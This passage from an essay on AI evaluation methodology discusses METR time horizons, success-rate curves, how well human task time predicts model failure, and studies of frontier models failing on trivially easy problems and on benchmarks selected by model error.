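and crosses 50% at t = 2^(α/β). The number β measures how much the model's chances fall each time the task doubles in length. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out, this is an application of item response theory. The logarithm of human time takes the place of the difficulty b, so the models' failures no longer determine how difficult an item is.

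A horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model works on them. Models usually finish a task several times faster. Stringing separate problems together doesn't increase the horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could work on them in parallel. METR intends its long tasks to be ones that can't be split this way, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

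By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than the original ones.

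### Horizons at higher success rates

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most uses, and time horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's August 2025 figures for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the curve, so we can extend it to higher success rates.

| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon | Basis |
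|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | about 9 minutes | the same curve, extended |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | the same curve, extended |

The last row is only an illustration. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A shortage of instances also limits what a perfect score on ZebraLogic or DeepRD can show.

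The ratio between the two horizons also varies by model. It was about 5.5 for GPT-5 and nearly 14 for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizons METR estimated in February 2026 as 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, then gave the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

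At a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can also vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Over all models and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with an expected 60% if only the model and the task's length mattered. Something other than length therefore determines which tasks a model can do, and rerunning a model on a task it failed often won't help.

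### How well human time predicts model failure

Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task is for models, then compared this with how long the task takes people. Longer tasks were generally more difficult, but length and difficulty were almost unrelated among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty could also rise unevenly with length among tasks longer than the current ones.

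The human completion times are uncertain, especially for long tasks. METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimates for the rest. Averaging only successful attempts also makes tasks look shorter, because it leaves out the people who gave up or got the task wrong.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with these problems in mind. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the longer tasks to more skilled people, which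 ErnestScribbler could not test.

Human time also predicts model success less well outside software. METR found little relation between the two on video-understanding tasks, and Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 for a broad range of economically relevant work. Even in AI research, success depends on more than how long a task takes people. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. When models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

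A horizon is therefore specific to a mix of tasks, just as an accuracy score is. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their companies with estimates on METR's scale. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of this gap may come from the estimates, which Naam took from a conversion of other benchmark scores, not from METR's own tests. But METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than most real work and that models do worse on messy ones.

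### Failures on easy problems

Both kinds of rating encourage people to assume that a model is safe to use on everything below a certain difficulty. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues tested this assumption on GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models that are now obsolete. They rated items by how difficult people expect them to be, using measures such as the number of carries in an addition. The models were more accurate on easier items but made mistakes at every level of difficulty. Newer versions avoided fewer questions than older ones, and often gave a wrong answer instead.

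Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, repeated the test with models that reason at length. They used simple tasks that can be made as tedious as one likes, such as counting how often certain words occur in a paragraph. The table shows the results for the longer of two sets of paragraphs, with 20 problems per setting. A problem counts as solved if at least one of five tries was right.

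| Words to count | o1 | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 95% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 95% | 35% | 30% | 40% |

o1's accuracy also fell below 40% when the paragraphs were about 13 times as long, even when it had to count only three words. Malek and colleagues argue that these problems become more tedious but not more difficult, and that small errors add up, as they do over the moves in Tower of Hanoi. By METR's definition, the problems hardly get longer either, because several people could each count part of the text.

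Some failures have causes other than tedium. On the shorter paragraphs, R1 solved 95% of the problems that involved counting one word but only 5% of those that involved counting one letter. The two tasks are about equally simple for a person, but models process text in chunks that usually contain several letters, which makes individual letters harder for them to count.

Malek and colleagues also took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few characters in each to make the answer obvious. One of the originals has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They can't, because the three numbers leave different remainders when divided by 3, and every meeting lowers each remainder by one (with 0 becoming 2), so the remainders stay different. If all the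 chameleons matched, the other two colours would both be at zero and have the same remainder.

The easy version changes the number of purple chameleons from 13 to 15, so they can pair up with the 15 yellow ones and all the chameleons end up maroon. Models did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the easy ones, often because they reused steps from the original solution.

To test whether the models could solve such easy problems at all, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of them, keeping the logic but changing the setting. The chameleons, for example, became fans of three football clubs. Every model did better on these versions, so at least some of the errors came from having memorized the famous puzzles. Llama 3.3's results on relabeled pigeonhole formulas suggest the opposite effect, in which familiar wording leads to the right answer.

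All the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, but the best models of late 2026 still have a smaller version of the problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer easily, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

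The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. The most consistent model scored 92.4%, and Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The stricter scoring explains some of this drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with unrelated errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. When given four tries, the five best models gave at least one correct answer in every family. On METR's tasks, by contrast, a model usually succeeds every time or fails every time. The exam is also mostly a test of vision at this level, since visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

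### When failure defines difficulty

The exam's scores do not show how often models answer simple questions correctly in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected the questions based on models' errors. They gave each candidate question to five models from the first half of 2026, four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. This favours questions that models often get wrong, but it also includes some that a model got wrong only by chance. If every model had a 99% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, the question would still have an 18% chance of being kept.

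Selecting questions because a model fails them can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each solve 90% of a large pool of questions, and their failures are independent. If a designer keeps only the questions that the first model always misses, the first model scores 0% on the resulting benchmark and the second scores 90%, although they are equally accurate on the full pool.

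Difficulty ratings from item response theory are circular even when nobody filters the questions, because the items rated difficult are by definition those that models tend to miss. Kordi and colleagues partly avoided this by testing models from the Qwen3 family, whose answers they had not used for the ratings. Accuracy still fell steadily from the easiest group of questions to the hardest. The ratings therefore capture a difficulty that models share, but its source could as easily be a gap in their training data as the amount of reasoning a question requires.

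A difficulty rating based on failure also cannot show that models fail on easy items. If most models miss the easy chameleon puzzle, it gets a high b and is classed as hard. Malek and colleagues could call it easy only because they judged it by other means. Search effort would support their judgment. A search program would solve the easy version in 15 steps if it kept pairing the same two colours, but it would have to exhaust every reachable combination before it could answer no to the original. Likewise, HRM's failures on Sudoku grids with one empty cell stand out only because those grids are trivial for a solver.

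Researchers can calculate solver effort before any model has tried an item, and the rating does not change when new models appear. They can also generate as many new instances as they like at a chosen difficulty. Human time has the first two advantages, but every new task requires more paid hours from people able to complete it. Neither measure is certain to predict which items models fail, and Verma's results suggest that solver effort may not predict this.

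Nguyen and Fithian's method could test this without circularity. They estimate each item's difficulty from the models' answers, then compare it with an external rating. They used human time, but any external rating would work in principle, including the number of solver conflicts. For formulas of the same size and type, the slope of estimated difficulty against conflicts would show whether more conflicts make a formula more difficult for models, and the scatter would show how much difficulty depends on other things. This would require results from many models on each formula, but Verma's main comparison had only three.
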